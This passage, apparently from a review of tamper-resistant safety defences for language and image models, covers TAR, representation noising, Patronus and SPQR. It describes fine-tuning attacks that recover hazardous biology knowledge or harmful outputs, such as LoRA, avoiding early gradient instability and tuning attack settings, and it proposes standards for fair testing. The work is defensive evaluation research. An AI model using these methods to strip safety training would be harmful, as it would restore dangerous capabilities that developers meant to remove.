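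Replacing the original training code with a widely used library made the attacks succeed more consistently, as did a small change to the training schedule. The model defended with TAR produced very large gradients in the attacker's first few steps, which probably disrupted the rest of the training. This seems to explain why the schedule change helped, and an attack that avoided the early instability recovered most of the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their entropy loss because an earlier loss disrupted only the start of an attack, but the new loss seems to have only partly solved that problem.

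The original tests already included one successful type of attack, LoRA, but only two of the 28 attacks used it. Twenty of the 28 were variations of the same fine-tuning on the same data. The attacks that worked best therefore counted for very little in the published average.

Qi and colleagues also questioned whether TAR removes knowledge. The first released model answered biology questions at the level of guessing in the standard test format. When they asked the same questions in the model's ordinary chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers, accuracy was above 45% without any fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the later release on the data that TAR was meant to preserve, which should contain no hazardous biology, and much of the hazardous knowledge came back. Harmless data couldn't have taught the model this, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

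Representation noising, which GIFT applies to image models, had similar problems in its original form for language models. With some of the published settings, the most successful of five attacks made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. Training on 100 harmless examples also restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. About three quarters of the original test questions had also appeared in the defence's training data. These results are a reason to be cautious about GIFT, although an image model could behave differently.

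In response, Tamirisa and colleagues removed hazardous text they had found in the supposedly harmless part of their training data and trained new models, which no longer had the weakness with the chat format. They also discovered that a software library had overridden their random seeds, so their tests had used only orders of examples that had occurred during training. After fixing this, they confirmed that results at 1,000 steps vary from run to run. They now average three runs per attack and claim resistance for only 500 steps, which Qi and colleagues' 1,000-step attacks don't directly contradict. However, Qi and colleagues found the new biology model overly sensitive to harmless biology questions and noticeably worse on a wider range of tasks.

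### Attackers who tune their attacks

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, gave the attacker a constrained problem of its own:

$$\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\;H\bigl(\phi(\theta)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G\bigl(\phi(\theta)\bigr)\ge 0.9\,G(\theta)$$

$H$ is a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, and $G$ is accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The limit excludes attacks that severely damage the model's general abilities. Without it, the highest harmfulness score for one 8-billion-parameter model came from an attack that cut its accuracy from 59% to 18%.

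One study ran nine types of attack on 21 language models, trying 40 settings for each combination of attack and model. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 while staying within the limit. TAR's worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, the only clear reduction among the five defended models. But before any attack, TAR's accuracy on the general test was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

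Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. TAR reduced average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. These tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, so they don't refute TAR's results on hazardous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues' own results for refusals were also weak.

The defences did better against a weaker attacker, limited to 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings, a defence called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, none of the tuned defences got the score below 0.82. A defence like this could help users who fine-tune on a large dataset without noticing a few bad examples in it, but presenting it as protection against someone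 who wants the harmful output would be misleading.

### When the fine-tuning is harmless

In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) tested how well safety methods for image models hold up when users with no bad intentions fine-tune the models. They fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 protected by eleven different safety methods, using ordinary photographs, captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi, and artistic and medical images. They then measured how much more often unsafe prompts produced unsafe images, and converted this into a robustness score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The table gives results for six of the methods. In every column except the last, fine-tuning could change all the U-Net's weights.

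| Method | Safety before fine-tuning | Photographs | Other languages | Art and medicine | Photographs, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 0.894 | 0.159 | 0.138 | 0.292 | 0.087 |
| STEREO | 0.992 | 0.383 | 0.340 | 0.826 | 0.923 |
| ESD | 0.936 | 0.684 | 0.291 | 0.652 | 0.950 |
| SalUn | 0.998 | 0.726 | 0.550 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.571 | 0.846 | 0.819 |
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.980 |

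A model's safety at release did not reliably predict its safety after fine-tuning. STEREO was one of the safest models at first but lost much of its protection after training on photographs. RECE, which builds on UCE, started out slightly less safe but held up best. AdvUnlearn did very badly. Yet when other researchers deliberately tried to restore Van Gogh's style through fine-tuning, it was the only method that resisted reasonably well, so resistance to one kind of fine-tuning evidently doesn't carry over to another.

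Users would have little reason to notice the problem, because the images usually improved. After fine-tuning on photographs, AdvUnlearn's FID fell by 57 points and its images matched the prompts better. Newer models had the same weakness. With ESD, the robustness score for photographs was 0.603 on Stable Diffusion XL and 0.559 on Stable Diffusion 3.

The scores are only useful for ranking the methods, because there is something wrong with the published formula:

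$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

$\Delta$ is the rise in harmfulness, apparently in percentage points. If fine-tuning changes nothing, $R$ is 0.5. SalUn's safety score of 0.998 means that 0.2% of its images were harmful before fine-tuning. If both scores come from the same prompts, harmfulness can't fall by more than 0.2 points, and $R$ can't exceed 0.55. But the table gives SalUn $R$ values of 0.726 and 1.000. Alam and colleagues must have calculated the scores in some other way, so readers can't use them to work out the number of unsafe images.

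Small differences between methods are also unreliable because the settings list only one random seed and the automatic classifiers make errors. In a check against human judgement, the classifiers missed 11% of unsafe images and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones.

The main comparison leaves out the defences that simulate an attacker's fine-tuning (Patronus, IMMA and meta-unlearning), as well as GIFT and resilient unlearning, a 2025 method designed to survive later fine-tuning. It is hard to guess how they would rank. Patronus trains the weights so that training steps on unsafe images have little effect, but fine-tuning on ordinary photographs would move the weights in other directions, and TAR lost its protection this way. Rival researchers have tested meta-unlearning, in the comparison with projected gradient unlearning described earlier, but they used only harmless concepts, so the results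 can't be compared with the figures for Patronus.

### What a fair test needs

Testing against attacks in the set $\Phi$ used for training mostly measures how well the training went. Li and colleagues did include several update rules and LoRA, which Patronus had not been trained against, but all their fine-tuning attacks used unsafe images. A fair test would add fine-tuning on harmless images, as well as attacks that don't involve training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that people who run a language model on their own computers may not need to change its weights, because manipulating its prompts or internal representations takes far fewer resources. The testers should also know how the defence works and design attacks for it. Qi and colleagues found a reliable attack on TAR only after studying why other attacks had been unstable.

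A claim that a defence withstands attack must state the attacker's budget. Qi and colleagues compare this with the rating of safes, where one standard certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A defence could be rated similarly for a stated number of images and steps and a list of permitted methods. The budget should include the attacker's search for good settings. Forty attempts of 500 steps come to 20,000 steps, so the first attacker needs far more steps to break a defence that fails in only one of 40 settings than one that fails in all of them. Later attackers don't need to search if the first one shares the result. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

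Testing with several seeds matters because an attacker can try again. If an attack succeeds in one run out of three, a single run will fail 67% of the time, and five runs will all fail 13% of the time. Five failures in a row are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an attack that works 45% of the time. Reports should therefore give the number of runs and the attacker's best result. Qi and colleagues recommend both in their checklist for testers, along with well-tested attack software and a broad set of benign tests.

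A defended model's performance on benign tasks needs to be measured at release and again after harmless fine-tuning. The second test should check whether the model has learned the new material as well as an undefended model would, and whether it is still safe. Tamirisa and colleagues tested both learning and safety after fine-tuning TAR on economics, but didn't compare it with an undefended model. Alam and colleagues tested both for image models. Li and colleagues tested neither for Patronus, so a developer can't tell whether customers could still adapt the defended model to their own pictures.

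Finally, a single trained model doesn't reveal what the safety cost. Tamirisa and colleagues trained their biology defence with two weights on the resistance loss:

| Weight on resistance | General knowledge | Hazardous biology after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 |
| 1 | 62.5 | 39.9 |
| 4 | 54.7 | 35.2 |

The loss of the first 4.8 points of general knowledge came with a 30.6-point drop in hazardous accuracy, or more than 6 points for each point lost. The loss of the next 7.8 points came with a further drop of only 4.7, or 0.6 for each point. A developer willing to lose up to 5 points of general knowledge would choose the lower weight, and many others might too once they saw how much more the higher one loses. Attacks as strong as those of Qi and colleagues would change these figures, and perhaps the choice, so a tester should repeat the strongest attacks at every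 tolerance. Li and colleagues published a single version of Patronus. Accepting slightly worse benign images might have made the U-Net much harder to retrain, or the same resistance might have been possible with less damage to benign images.
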